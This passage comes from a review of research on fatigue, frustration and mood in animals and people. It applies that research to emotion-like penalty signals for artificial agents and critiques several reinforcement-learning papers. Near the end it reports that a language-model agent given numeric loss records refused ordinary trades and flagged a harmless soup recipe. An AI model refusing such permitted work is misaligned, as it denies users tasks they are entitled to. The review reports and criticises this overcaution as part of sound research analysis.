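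The evidence for such a resource is weak. Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, note that several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, have challenged the original findings. It is also unclear what the resource would be. Glucose is a common suggestion, but people's glucose levels seem unrelated to how well they plan and control their behaviour. Vision is also among the brain's largest users of glucose, so if glucose were the resource, recognising faces should be more tiring than multi-digit arithmetic, but the opposite seems true.

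These objections apply only to mental fatigue. A packer who lifts boxes all day also has tired muscles, and a spent resource is a more plausible explanation for those.

### Fatigue as the cost of carrying on

In 2013 Kurzban, Duckworth, Kable and Myers proposed that the feeling of mental effort signals an *opportunity cost*, the value of what else a person could do with the same attention. Suppose a packer earns 10 points an hour. In the morning, the best other use of her attention is worth 6 points an hour, so she is happy to pack. By mid-afternoon her messages have piled up, and answering them would be worth 12 points an hour. She now loses 2 points for each hour she packs, and on this theory she feels the loss as tiredness, even though she is packing as fast as before.

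If her pay rose to 15 points an hour, packing would be the better choice again and she should recover some of her energy. If her fatigue came from a depleted resource, a pay rise would not restore it.

Agrawal and colleagues accept the general idea but think a complete theory must also explain what the alternatives are and why they become more valuable over time. In the example, messages are an alternative that becomes more valuable over time, but people also get tired when nothing else is waiting for them. Agrawal and colleagues propose that rest is itself a valuable alternative, because a resting brain continues to learn.

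They base this on *replay*. Some cells in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, become active when a rat is in a particular place. While the rat is standing still or asleep, the same cells often fire in sequence, as if the rat were running along a path. This seldom happens while the rat is walking, probably because the cells can represent only one location at a time. A rat therefore has to stop to replay, and it collects no food in the meantime.

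In their model, an agent learns from experience how much reward each action brings. It also learns where each action leads. During a replay, it goes over one remembered step and uses this knowledge to correct the value it has stored. The correction is useful only if it improves a later choice, so

value of a replay = gain × need

The *gain* is the extra reward the agent can expect from a location after the correction, allowing for the delay. The *need* is the number of times it expects to visit that location, with later visits discounted. The agent finds its most valuable replay and rests if its value is above zero. Agrawal and colleagues propose that people feel this value as fatigue.

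Suppose an agent expects 10 points from a junction but could find a route worth 12 by replaying its experience. If the delay reduces the 12 points by a tenth, to 10.8, the gain is 0.8 per visit. With five expected visits, the replay is worth 4 points, so the agent should rest. Later, the best remaining correction would raise the 10 points only to 10.5, which the delay reduces to 9.45. The gain is now −0.55 per visit, so the agent should keep working.

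The value of rest therefore rises and then falls as the agent learns. Agrawal and colleagues simulated an agent looking for a reward on a grid. At first it didn't replay because it knew too little about the grid. Once it had some experience but was still choosing badly, it replayed a lot, and they identify this stage with fatigue. Finally it chose well enough that replay was no longer worth the time, and it acted automatically.

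### Testing the value of rest

Agrawal and colleagues use the model to explain three experiments on people. In the first, Helton and Russell (2015) interrupted participants during a vigilance task, which requires watching for a signal for long periods. Participants who rested did best afterwards, those who continued the task did worst, and those who switched to another task fell in between. The more the other task resembled the original, the less the break helped. In the model, this is because a similar task uses the same mental processes as replay, which leaves less opportunity for replay.

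Kool and Botvinick (2014) let people divide an hour between a hard memory task and an easy one. In the hard task, a *three-back*, participants reported whether each item in a series matched the one three places earlier. In the easy task, a *one-back*, they compared each item with the previous one. More time on the three-back earned more money, but participants still spent time on both. Agrawal and colleagues' agent also alternates between work and rest, depending on which is currently worth more.

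Blain, Hollard and Pessiglione (2016) ran the experiment most relevant to the two-sided scheme. For six hours, one group did easy tasks, including the one-back, and another did hard ones, including the three-back. Every half hour, both groups chose between smaller rewards soon and larger ones later. Only the hard-task group became increasingly impatient over the day. If impatience is a fair measure of fatigue, the hard tasks were more tiring. Yet the two groups performed about equally well throughout, so a penalty based only on performance would have been about the same for both.

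The simulated agent also replayed less on an easier grid, because it learned the grid sooner. However, performance in the six-hour experiment stayed steady, which suggests that participants were not learning much. The value of replay should then have been low or falling, yet the hard-task group kept getting more impatient. Vigilance tasks are also fairly simple, so it is hard to see what someone would learn from hours of replaying them. The model may be right that rest is useful but wrong that replay is the reason.

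Agrawal and colleagues raise another difficulty with their own theory. If fatigue depends on replay in the hippocampus, people with hippocampal damage might not get tired, but they probably do. They suggest that the brain may have other ways of learning during rest, or that the frontal areas that estimate the value of replay could keep producing fatigue even when replay no longer works. Both suggestions are plausible, but they make the theory harder to refute.

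### Boredom with easy work

People also lose interest in tasks that are too easy to be tiring. Agrawal and colleagues explain boredom as the value of exploring other tasks. They illustrate this value with the bonus that the UCB algorithm gives to seldom-tried options:

bonus = √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

Here n is the number of choices the agent has made, and nᵢ is the number of times it has chosen option i. Suppose a packer has chosen packing 90 times and sorting 10 times. The bonus is 0.32 for packing and 0.96 for sorting, a difference of 0.64. If packing normally earns 0.7 points more than sorting, the packer should keep packing. After another 100 rounds of packing, the bonuses are 0.24 and 1.03. The difference is now 0.79, so the packer should try sorting, even though packing still normally earns 0.7 points more.

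A very able packer might therefore slow down because of boredom. But boredom in this model depends on how long the packer has neglected other tasks, so a packer who had filled exactly 100 boxes on every shift for a year would be bored too. A robot with only one task would have nothing to switch to.

### A running total of effort

An engineer who wants a fatigue signal but has no use for replay can model fatigue as a running total of effort that gradually fades:

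Fₜ₊₁ = 0.9·Fₜ + effort

If the agent starts fresh and makes an effort of 1 every hour, F is 1 after the first hour, 6.5 after ten hours and 8.8 after twenty. It levels off at 10, where the tenth that fades each hour equals the effort added. When the agent rests, F falls by a tenth each hour and halves in about 6.6 hours.

This signal fits the six-hour experiment better than a surplus penalty, because the three-back takes more effort than the one-back even when people do both equally well. The table compares the two signals for an artificial packer with a baseline of 10 boxes an hour and a surplus penalty of 2 points per box.

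| Situation | Boxes per hour | Effort per hour | F in the long run | Surplus penalty per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Working flat out | 14 | 2 | 20 | 8 |
| New machine does the lifting | 14 | 0.5 | 5 | 8 |
| Broken conveyor, carrying by hand | 6 | 2 | 20 | 0 |

The signals agree only when extra output takes extra effort. A new machine lets the packer exceed its baseline easily and end up less tired than usual, while a broken conveyor leaves it exhausted even though it falls well short of its baseline.

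Subtracting F from reward would not by itself make the packer take breaks. Each unit of effort adds 1 to F immediately, 0.9 an hour later, then 0.81 and so on, for a total of 10. Without discounting, a unit of effort therefore lowers total reward by the same amount whenever the packer makes it, so the packer has no reason to stop and recover. Subtracting the square of F instead would favour an even pace. If the packer alternates between ten hours at an effort of 2 and ten hours of rest, F swings between 5.2 and 14.8, and its square averages 108.5, compared with 100 for a steady effort of 1. Rest would be worthwhile if tiredness made the work worse, so that a rested packer filled more boxes for the same effort.

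### The double runway

Irritability is more plausibly a response to shortfall. Researchers use the term *frustrative nonreward* for the reaction of an animal or person to getting less reward than expected. Green, Leibenluft and colleagues (2026), in *Frustrative nonreward*, trace the concept to experiments in the 1920s. In one, monkeys that expected a banana found a piece of lettuce instead. They rejected the lettuce, which they would normally have eaten, and some became aggressive towards the experimenter.

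Abram Amsel and Jacqueline Roussel ran the standard experiment in 1952. Amsel wanted to show that a missing reward energises an animal and is not merely the absence of something pleasant. Amsel's *The Origin of the "Frustration Effect"* (1991) describes how they joined two straight runways so that the goal box of the first was also the start of the second. Hungry rats learned to expect food at the end of both. Amsel and Roussel then left the first goal box empty on a random half of the runs and timed the rats in the second runway. The rats ran faster after finding the box empty than after finding food.

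One objection is that food slowed the rats down by making them less hungry. Bower (1962), in *The Influence of Graded Reductions in Reward and Prior Frustrating Events*, varied the amount of food to see whether expectation mattered. He trained ten rats for 33 days, with eight pellets in each of the first two goal boxes and one in a third. On some later runs, he changed the number of pellets in the first box. The rats' average speed score in the second runway was 130 after the usual eight pellets and 164, or 26% higher, after none. Each rat's average speed rose with every step down from 8 pellets to 6, 4, 1 and 0.

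Bower repeated the experiment with 16 rats that had learned to expect four pellets. A straight line accounted for almost all the variation between the different rewards, which matches the shape of the linear irritability penalty. Comparing the two experiments, he suggested that frustration depends on the percentage by which reward falls short. A drop from eight pellets to four would then be about as frustrating as a drop from four to two. Finding too little food in the first box also made the rats run faster in the third runway as well as the second, so the frustration carried over.

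The experiment also included rewards above the usual level. The rats ran the second runway more slowly after 12 or 16 pellets than after eight. This is the closest result here to a limit on excess, but it isn't good evidence for a fatigue signal because the rats had received more food than expected, not worked harder than usual. Bower also acknowledged that very large meals would make them less hungry.

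Bower also offered an explanation that does not involve frustration. The first runway makes a rat excited about food, and if the food does not come, the leftover excitement speeds up its next run. He did not settle which explanation was right. Later evidence supports the view that a missing reward is unpleasant. Green and colleagues report that it raises stress hormones and makes animals try to escape, and that anti-anxiety drugs reduce its effects.

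The speeding up does not always occur. Cole and Van Fleet, in *The frustration effect as a function of interoceptive and exteroceptive cues*, used a lever-pressing version of the double runway and found no sign that rats responded faster after a missing reward. In another lever-pressing experiment, described by Green and colleagues, the effect appeared when the two parts of each trial were 2 seconds apart and disappeared when they were 20 seconds apart. With the longer wait, responses after a missing reward became slower and responses after a reward became faster. Frustration and the temporary effect of eating therefore both contribute, and both wear off quickly.

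### From frustration to irritability

Irritability differs from frustration. Clinicians define irritability as a proneness to anger, so it is more like a high penalty weight than the penalty on any one shift. Green and colleagues argue that trouble tolerating frustration is a core mechanism of irritability. When young people rated their moods three times a day, frustration was the symptom most closely connected with the other signs of irritability.

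Experiments on people mostly support a connection between frustration and irritability, though often a weak one. In *Excessive response to provocation rather than disinhibition mediates irritable behaviour*, people with Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, reported more irritability than healthy participants after a task that withheld expected rewards. Patients with a history of irritability reacted more strongly than other patients. In *Functional connectivity during frustration*, 69 young people had brain scans during a partly rigged task. Patterns of brain activity during the frustrating parts predicted how irritable they said they were, but the correlation was only 0.24. In *Behavioural and physiological response to frustration in autistic youth*, 52 autistic adolescents faced unexpected delays, and the link between their irritability and how they pressed a button while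 waiting was marginal.

Perceived threats can also trigger irritability, even in a child who hasn't failed at anything. *Irritability in Youths* proposes that severe irritability can arise either from unusual responses to missing rewards or from a tendency to approach threats instead of avoiding them.

### Renewed effort, giving up and aggression

An irritability signal is useful to a designer only if it brings performance back up. Amsel and Roussel's rats could not recover the missing food by running faster, because the first goal box was empty whatever they did.

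In *A New Behavioral Paradigm for Frustrative Nonreward in Juvenile Mice* (2023), Naik, Ma and colleagues gave thirsty young mice a task in which extra effort could help. The mice ran back and forth along a 50-centimetre track and got a drop of water each time they poked the port at the opposite end. After three days of training, one group continued to get water for every correct poke, while the other got it for only 50% of them on the fourth day and 20% on the fifth.

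The frustrated mice visited the ports more often and ran faster. At 20%, though, a mouse would need five times as many correct visits as before to get the same amount of water. On the sixth day neither group received any water, but the frustrated mice still visited the ports more than the others did.

The frustrated mice were also more aggressive than the control mice, attacking sooner, more often and for longer when Naik and colleagues put a smaller, unfamiliar mouse into the home cage. Even females attacked, although females of this strain seldom do. Thirsty mice that had not done the task did not become more aggressive, so thirst alone does not explain the attacks.

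Frustration can make people work faster without working better. *Drift‐Diffusion Modeling of Attentional Shifting During Frustration* (2025) analyses data from 152 young adults who did a reaction-time task in which a computer took money away after 60% of correct responses. Those who felt more frustrated had a lower *decision threshold*, meaning they responded based on less evidence. A packer in this state might work faster and put more wrong items in the boxes.

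Frustration can also lead an animal to do less. Hungry rats that had spent ten sessions drinking a 32% sugar solution drank much less when experimenters switched them to 4%. Over the following sessions, they adjusted to the lower reward without getting the old one back, and their drinking recovered to the level of rats that had only ever had the weaker solution.

Several things affect whether an animal tries harder or gives up. According to one theory Green and colleagues describe, a frustrated animal first puts more energy into what it was doing. If that fails, it looks for other ways to get the reward, and finally it stops trying or switches to another goal. The animal's need also matters. Rats that aren't hungry don't show the drop in drinking, probably because they no longer care enough about the sugar.

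Past experience also has a large effect. Animals and people rewarded on only some attempts persist much longer after the rewards stop than those rewarded every time. Amsel's explanation is that frustration has often come just before food, so the animals learn to continue when they feel it. This persistence can carry over to a new task that requires a different response. In rats, some dopamine neurons become more active when an expected reward doesn't come. Stimulating these neurons' connections to a reward area of the brain kept the rats pursuing a reward that no longer came.

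A good alternative makes switching more likely. In one experiment, rats preferred a lever that signalled 12 food pellets to one that signalled two. When the experimenters cut the 12 pellets to two, the rats came to prefer the other lever, although both now signalled the same amount. One theory is that frustration evolved to break an animal's attachment to a place that no longer provides food. If so, frustration often works by getting the animal to leave, and a packer that copied it might respond to a jam by abandoning the conveyor.

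It is less clear when frustration leads to aggression. Pigeons attacked another pigeon, or even a stuffed one, when pecking stopped producing food, though less if they had not been short of food beforehand. Squirrels bit a locked food box. But dominant male rats became less aggressive towards a familiar companion after water replaced their sugar solution. Green and colleagues suggest that it may matter whether the animal has to work for the reward and whether the disappointment is repeated, but they leave the question open.

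An artificial packer does not have to inherit any of these responses. If it learns from an irritability penalty, it will tend to repeat whatever reduces the penalty, so the designer has to make sure that clearing the jam reduces it more than the alternatives do.

### Irritation between partners

Anger can restore a reward by changing what somebody else does. *A Model of Risk and Mental State Shifts during Social Interaction* (2017) studies this in a game between an investor, who entrusts money to a partner, and a trustee, who decides how much to give back. Each player has one policy for when they are calm and another for when they are irritated, and the model mixes them:

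policy = (1 − v) × calm policy + v × irritated policy

The weight v measures how irritated the player is. Suppose a calm investor makes a generous investment 80% of the time and an irritated investor does so 20% of the time. An investor with v = 0.5 then makes one 50% of the time.

The players also estimate how irritable their partner is. In one exchange, a trustee realises they could lose money by annoying the investor further, so they return more than the investor expects. The irritated investor benefits because the trustee works to repair the relationship. An irritated packer could benefit in the same way if a supervisor noticed its irritation and sent someone to fix the conveyor.

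In the model, players do not anticipate their own future irritation, but an agent that learns long-run values would take future penalties into account.

### Mood as a running average of surprises

A single disappointment may make someone irritable for a moment, but a run of them can put her in a bad mood. Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, describe mood as a summary of whether recent outcomes have been better or worse than expected. The paper *Navigating Uncertainty* sets out a version of this idea by Eldar and Niv, in which mood m moves a fraction η of the way towards each new surprise δ:

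m ← m + η(δ − m)

With η = 0.1, the mood update becomes 0.9·m + 0.1·δ, which has the same form as the running total of effort. A bad mood would therefore also halve in about 6.6 steps without further surprises. Fatigue and mood can still respond to completely different events, because fatigue is computed from effort and mood from surprises.

Bennett, Davidson and Niv generalise the idea by replacing surprise with *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than what the agent would usually do in that situation. This ties mood more closely to the agent's own choices, which would suit a designer who wants irritability to respond to poor performance and not just to bad luck.

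Eldar and colleagues think that mood helps animals learn. If an animal finds more fruit than expected on several trees in a row, the season has probably improved and other trees will have more fruit too. A good mood makes each new piece of fruit seem better than it is, so the animal raises its expectations faster. When winter approaches, a bad mood helps it lower them faster.

One experiment showed this bias with a wheel of fortune. Participants played one set of slot machines, won or lost $7 on the wheel, and then played a second set with similar odds. Among people who described themselves as emotionally unstable, winners later preferred the second set and losers preferred the first.

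Mood returns to a baseline, but performance may not recover with it. If a packer's output drops permanently from 100 boxes to 60, her expectation falls too, and her mood recovers once she is used to filling 60.

A low mood can persist if expectations adjust badly. Suppose a packer is equally likely to fill 60 or 140 boxes in a shift, and she learns twice as fast from good surprises as from bad ones. Her expectation will settle at around 113 boxes, although she averages 100, so she will keep being disappointed by an average of about 13 boxes per shift.

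A bad mood can also feed itself by making later outcomes seem worse than they are. Eldar and Niv represent this as

perceived reward = r × cᵐ

where r is the actual reward and c determines the effect of mood. With c = 2 and a mood of −0.5, a reward of 10 seems like 7.1, which is likely to cause another disappointment. With c = 0.5 it seems like 14.1, which helps mood to recover. Only a c below 1 gives the negative feedback that the emotional scheme needs. Eldar and colleagues suggest that the opposite kind of feedback may contribute to depression and to the mood swings of bipolar disorder.

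### How well the mapping fits

The table applies these findings to shifts on which the two-sided scheme and the evidence from people and animals can disagree.

| Shift | Two-sided scheme | Likely response in people or animals |
|---|---|---|
| 140 boxes, with a machine doing the heavy work | Fatigue | Little fatigue, perhaps boredom |
| 100 boxes, after hours of hard effort | No penalty | Fatigue |
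| 60 boxes and lower pay, after an unexpected jam | Irritability | Frustration |
| 60 boxes and lower pay, after a jam announced in advance | Irritability | Less frustration |
| 100 boxes, but with pay for only 60 | No penalty | Frustration |

The evidence supports the link between shortfall and irritability when the shortfall is in reward and is unexpected. *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* notes that bad outcomes feel worse when people did not expect them, so announcing the jam should help. The biological baseline is therefore a forecast, and like any moving baseline, it can drift.

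None of the accounts of fatigue supports linking it to excess. A designer may still want to penalise surplus boxes, but would have to justify that on engineering grounds. A fatigue signal that copied the human one would penalise effort instead, and a packer with a good enough machine could fill 1,000 boxes a shift with too little effort to get tired.

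## Artificial emotion signals that have been tested

A designer can tie an emotion-like signal to any event and let it change any part of an agent, even if human emotions don't work that way. Researchers have tried many combinations of events and effects since the 1990s, usually hoping to make the agent learn faster or cope better with change. Their experiments give some idea of whether a negative state after a failure helps an agent recover.

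### Four places to put an emotion

Moerland and colleagues, in their 2017 survey, found that an emotion can enter a learning agent at four points. For an artificial packer's irritability, these would be:

- the reward, from which the designer subtracts a penalty, as in the two-sided scheme
- the state, so that the packer can observe its own irritability and learn different habits for calm and irritable shifts
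- the learning settings, such as how far each surprise changes the packer's estimates
- the choice of action, so that an irritable packer is more likely to try something new

In some papers, the emotion only shows people how the agent is doing, for instance through a robot's facial expression.

One of the earliest systems, by Gadanho and Hallam (1998), made emotion part of the reward. Its agent had internal variables such as hunger, pain from collisions, and a restlessness that rose when the agent made no progress. High restlessness counted as anger, and the agent earned reward for positive emotions. The social robot Maggie instead had emotion in its state, the robot's description of its situation. When something triggered fear, the fear replaced the robot's most pressing need in the state, so Maggie learned separate action values for frightening situations.

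Von Haugwitz and colleagues (2012) used anger to set an agent's *temperature*, which determines how randomly it chooses. Under the usual rule, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(value/temperature). Suppose a packer estimates that clearing a jam is worth 2 points and waiting is worth 1. At a temperature of 1, it clears the jam 73% of the time, and at a temperature of 5 only 55% of the time. This kind of anger makes the packer try the lower-valued option more often, which helps if its estimates are wrong but worsens its performance if they are right.

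Frustration had a more drastic effect in systems by Tsankova (2002) and Hasson and colleagues (2011), where a high level made the agent switch behaviours. Five of the surveyed systems had a tiredness or sleep drive, but it measured a shortage of energy rather than a surplus of output.

Many of the emotional agents earned more reward, learned faster or had fewer collisions than agents without emotions. However, two of the systems gave only their emotional agents an estimate of the distance to the goal. Moerland and colleagues also found that no researchers had reused anyone else's test scenario, and that many papers left out details needed to repeat the work. Most test worlds were small. The survey is therefore better evidence that researchers can build emotions into agents in these ways than that doing so improves the agents.

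### Stress that speeds up learning

Tiwari's "Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals", a single-author preprint from December 2025, works through the learning settings. The paper includes experiments, with results averaged over five training runs, although its abstract only hypothesises that the method will beat standard ones.

The agent has three signals. *Stress* rises when outcomes are worse than predicted and makes the agent learn faster. *Curiosity* rises when the agent's model of its surroundings makes mistakes, and it controls how randomly the agent acts. *Confidence* rises when the agent's value estimates are steady, and it limits how much each update can change the policy.

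Stress is the closest to an irritability signal. At each step, it keeps 95% of its previous level and adds 5% of any negative temporal-difference error:

stress ← 0.95 × stress + 0.05 × max(0, −δ)

learning rate = 0.0003 × (1 + 5 × tanh(stress))

Because tanh rises from 0 towards 1, stress can multiply the learning rate by at most six. Positive errors don't affect stress, so nothing in this formula corresponds to fatigue.

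Tiwari tested the stress signal on a standard task in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. After 500 attempts, he roughly tripled gravity and doubled the weight of the pole, without giving the agent any direct information about the change. The agent's stress signal rose from 0 to 3.5, which raised its learning rate to 0.0018, and it recovered after about 45 more attempts. An agent using PPO, a popular policy-gradient method, never recovered.

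The comparison is unfair to PPO, because its learning rate had decayed to 0.00001 by then, while the stressed agent's was 180 times as high. Tiwari says that his agent also failed when he switched off the effect of stress on learning, but he gives no figures for that version. He doesn't report a test against PPO with a constant high learning rate, which would show whether the agent needed a stress signal.

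Stress also failed to correct itself in this experiment. It was about 3.5 while the agent recovered, then settled at about 4 afterwards. By the formula, the learning rate would have stayed at almost six times its base value. Tiwari explains that the new conditions were less predictable, so the agent kept being surprised. The lasting stress may be useful for adapting to the next change.

This may be because stress counts only negative errors. Suppose a packer handles either 60 or 140 boxes per shift at random and correctly expects an average of 100. Its errors of −40 and +40 cancel out, so it has nothing to learn, but its stress still settles at an average of about 20, which keeps the learning rate at its maximum. A running average of all errors, as in Eldar and Niv's model of mood, would stay near zero. Tiwari acknowledges that an agent too sensitive to stress may mistake noise for a real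 change.

In a second task, the agent had to find a single goal in a 20-by-20 maze. It succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 12% for PPO and 55% for PPO with an added reward for novelty. Tiwari credits curiosity, saying that falling curiosity made the agent act less randomly and move on to new areas. But his formula makes the agent act more randomly when curiosity is low.

Tiwari reports that the novelty-seeking agent took more than 800 attempts to recover from the change in gravity, but he also describes runs of 1,000 attempts with the change halfway through, which leaves only 500 attempts for recovery. He announces a third task, in which the agent must unlearn a rule that has reversed, but reports no results for it. The paper plausibly shows that faster learning helps after a sudden change, but it is weak evidence that stress is a good way to decide when to speed up learning.

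### An agent that infers its own pain

Petrowski and Gašić (2026), in *Exploration Through Introspection*, put a negative state into the reward. They began with the happiness formula of Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, which combines the task reward with comparisons to an expectation and an aspiration level. From this they subtracted pain:

well-being = happiness − w₄ × pain

Pain is the agent's estimate of the probability that it is in a painful state. At each step, the agent treats negative happiness as a sign of harm and zero or positive happiness as a sign that all is well. It then updates its estimate with a *hidden Markov model*, a standard method for inferring an unseen state from a series of clues.

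Petrowski and Gašić compared two versions. In the "normal pain" version, harmful signs are eight times as likely when the agent is in pain as when it is not. The resulting signal responds quickly and corrects itself. After a long run of good signs, the agent's estimate of pain is about 5%. A single bad sign raises it to 67%, and a good one then brings it down to 8%.

In the "chronic pain" version, pain tends to persist. The clues, meant to be ambiguous, are useless because a harmful sign has a 60% probability whether or not the agent is in pain. The agent's estimate of the probability that it is in pain therefore stays at about 78% whatever happens. Petrowski and Gašić note that chronic pain comes close to a constant deduction, like an aspiration level, and with the numbers they used, the two are practically the same.

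They tested both versions on a seven-by-seven grid with food on one square. In the harder test, the food moved to another corner every 1,250 steps of a 5,000-step life. The table gives the average number of steps the best agents of each type spent on the food square.

| Happiness based on | No pain | Normal pain | Chronic pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 1,587 | 3,102 | 4,143 |
| Task reward and expectation | 2,371 | 3,814 | 4,215 |
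| Task reward, expectation and aspiration | 4,195 | 4,210 | 4,236 |

Pain made a large difference in the first two rows, but only a 1% difference in the last, where the agents already had an aspiration level. This suggests that pain helped mostly by making empty squares unattractive, which the aspiration level already does. The best chronic-pain agent in the first row received 0.7 for food but lost 0.7 to pain at every step, so its well-being was zero on the food and −0.7 everywhere else.

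The normal-pain agent in the first row did not respond to events either. Its happiness depended only on the task reward, which was never negative, so it never received a sign of harm. In the second row, where its pain could change with events, it still did worse than the agent with constant pain. When the food stayed in one place, the two versions did equally well.

These results are for the best of 312,130 reward functions in each environment. The agents with pain had an extra weight to adjust, which gave the search more chances to find a good reward function. With worse settings, chronic pain could be harmful. Among agents with a task reward and an expectation, it produced the worst performers as well as the best.

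Chronic pain also kept the agent's total well-being negative throughout its life. Petrowski and Gašić compare this with addiction, in which a drug brings only brief relief from a bad state. A penalty that does not depend on what the agent does can still make it search harder and improve its performance, but it cannot signal when the agent has done enough and should stop.

### Eight emotions and five slot machines

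Kim and Kang (2026) tested a more elaborate system in a peer-reviewed journal paper, *Biologically-inspired emotional processing for adaptive decision-making in non-stationary environments*. Their agent has signals for fear, joy, hope, sadness, curiosity, anger, pride and shame. These signals directly affect which actions it chooses, and strong emotions also make it learn faster. The agent also has a memory of surprising events and an adjustable learning rate inspired by dopamine.

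Anger again resembles the irritability signal. It starts when a reward is more than 0.2 below what the agent expected, and it makes the agent try something other than its last choice. For example, an agent that expects 0.8 from an option and gets 0.5 becomes angry and is more likely to try another. Sadness follows a longer run of poor rewards and makes the agent explore less. High rewards produce joy and sustained success produces pride. Both reinforce what the agent is doing, so nothing discourages it from doing too well.

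Kim and Kang gave the agent a bandit problem with five options and 200 choices per run. They used three settings:

- In the sudden reversal, one option was best for the first 100 choices and another was best afterwards.
- In the regular alternation, the best option switched back and forth every 40 choices.
- In the random changes, the best option changed at three unpredictable times, and brief false spikes in reward made the changes harder to detect.

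Each agent ran 3,600 times in each setting. The table shows average rewards for the emotional agent and three of its six rivals. UCB favours rarely tried options, and its sliding-window version uses only recent results. Thompson sampling chooses each option in proportion to its probability of being the best, and its adaptive version gradually gives less weight to old evidence.

| Agent | Sudden reversal | Regular alternation | Random changes |
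|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional agent | 0.819 | 0.801 | 0.762 |
| UCB | 0.769 | 0.852 | 0.674 |
| Sliding-window UCB | 0.601 | 0.643 | 0.551 |
| Adaptive Thompson sampling | 0.603 | 0.554 | 0.525 |

The emotional agent won in the two unpredictable settings, but ordinary UCB beat it when the changes were regular. Kim and Kang think fear and curiosity kept it exploring unnecessarily. The signals also fade slowly. At 4% per choice, they take about 17 choices to halve, which is a large part of a 40-choice phase.

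The victories are weak evidence that the emotions helped, however. When Kim and Kang removed the emotions and kept everything else, the agent received 0.05% more reward in the sudden reversal and recovered very slightly faster. Anger should have been most useful in this setting, where a reliable choice suddenly stopped being rewarded.

Removing the emotions, the memory and the adjustable learning rate together lowered the reward by 2.24%, more than the sum of their separate effects, and recovery took 10 choices instead of 7. Kim and Kang conclude that the parts work together, which may be true. But a 2.24% reduction still leaves an average reward of about 0.801, well above UCB's 0.769, so most of the full agent's advantage over UCB in that setting must have come from something other than these three features.

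Part of the emotional agent's advantage may have come from how Kim and Kang set up the comparison. They chose some of the emotional thresholds to suit the amount of noise in their settings. They also gave sliding-window UCB an exploration setting four times as high as ordinary UCB's, which may have made it choose poor options too often. The emotional agent's memory used the time elapsed in each run, and after random changes it may have received clues about the current phase, a possible advantage that Kim and Kang acknowledge. The agent needed about ten times as much computing time as UCB.

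### One agent's distress in another

Two of the survey's entry points produce very different behaviour when another agent is in distress. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, simulated a pair of agents based on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, can eat its food or pass it to the other, the Partner, which cannot get food on its own.

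Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of becoming low at each step unless the agent gets food. If either agent's energy stays low for ten steps, the episode ends. The Possessor's reward is the fall in its drive, as in other homeostatic agents.

Yoshida and Man compared four conditions. The Possessor could care only about its own energy, also see the Partner's energy, have the Partner's drive added to its own, or have both of these abilities. Seeing the Partner's energy changes the Possessor's state, while adding the Partner's drive changes its reward:

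drive = own drive + 0.5 × Partner's drive

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, an extended version from 2025, reports the numbers for this experiment. An agent's drive is 3.00 when its energy is low and 0.05 when it is high, so a hungry Possessor earns about 2.94 points by eating. Without coupling, the Possessor earns nothing by feeding a hungry Partner and takes a 10% risk of becoming hungry itself. With coupling, it earns half of 2.94, or 1.47 points, while the risk lowers its expected reward by about 0.29. A coupled Possessor should therefore feed the Partner when its own energy is high, and feed itself first when both are hungry.

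The simulations matched this reasoning. Over 20 training runs per condition, Possessors without coupling rarely passed food, even when they could see that the Partner was starving. With coupling, they kept both agents alive for much longer. Coupled Possessors that could not see the Partner's energy passed food very often, while those that could see it passed food mainly when the Partner needed it.

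The Possessor let the Partner starve even though this ended the episode for both of them. A drive-reduction reward helps explain this, because an agent already at its set point can expect no further reward from staying there, so it loses no reward when the episode ends.

Yoshida and Man found the same pattern in two larger worlds. In one, the Possessor had to fetch food from the far end of a corridor and carry it to the Partner. In the other, both agents could move around a field, but either could have an accident that left it unable to move until its partner fed it. Even though each agent would sometimes need the other's help, helping did not appear without coupling.

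The corridor and field worlds also contain a two-sided penalty. Energy has a set point of zero, and the drive is the square of the energy, so too much energy is as bad as too little. In the corridor, coupled Possessors that could not see the Partner's energy fed it at many different energy levels, and the Partner's drive varied widely. Coupling gave the Possessors a reason to help, but they also needed to know the Partner's energy to help well.

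As expected, an agent helps when its reward includes another's welfare. Observation alone did not produce help, which shows that an agent can detect another's distress without having any incentive to relieve it. A designer who wanted a packer to help a struggling colleague would need to include the colleague's shortfall in the packer's own penalty, not just show the packer a display of the colleague's irritability.

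In the 2025 version, agents also learn to infer each other's energy. Each agent expresses its energy as a pattern of five numbers. It learns from its own patterns what energy level each one indicates, then interprets its partner's patterns the same way. This works only if both agents express the same state in the same way. That condition would not hold for a machine that tried to infer a human's distress from its own signals.

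### Losses written into a language model's prompt

An agent built on a language model often keeps the same parameters while people use it, so it needs a different approach. In *Emotional Cost Functions for AI Safety*, Mopgar (2026) gives such an agent a first-person story about the harm it has caused and inserts the story into every prompt. The paper is an unreviewed preprint by an independent researcher.

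After a serious loss, the language model writes a story about what happened, what it means in light of earlier losses, and how it feels to live with it. Before each later response, the agent answers prompts about what it is carrying from the past, what the worst outcome would be and how much dread it feels. It then updates the story. Despite the name, no cost function trains this agent. The story affects the agent through its state, by changing what the model reads, and leaves the reward and parameters unchanged.

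Mopgar's main claim is that stories of suffering teach more precise caution than numerical penalties. In one test, three agents "lost" $8,000 and then $30,000 on imaginary trades. Each agent's prompt described the losses differently. Each agent then considered a very risky trade and a moderate one, with ten runs per agent.

| Description of past losses | Very risky trade | Moderate trade |
|---|---|---|
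| Numbers only | refused in 10 runs | refused in 9 runs, invested less in 1 |
| Plain account of events | refused in 10 runs | invested less in 10 runs |
| Story of suffering | refused in 10 runs | invested less in 9 runs, refused in 1 |

The agent given numbers became too cautious, but the plain account worked at least as well as the story of suffering. The numerical agent also had less information, because its prompt gave the sizes of the losses and penalties of −0.08 and −0.30 but not the kinds of trade that had caused them. It therefore could not tell whether the new trade was similar. In reinforcement learning, a penalty is linked to the situation and action that led to it. The test therefore shows that a language model needs to know what went wrong, but it is weak evidence about numerical penalties in general.

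A second test gave the same result. The agents moderated online posts after one wrongful removal and one failure to remove harmful advice. The numerical agent flagged a harmless soup recipe in three of its five runs, while the other two agents allowed it in all five of theirs.

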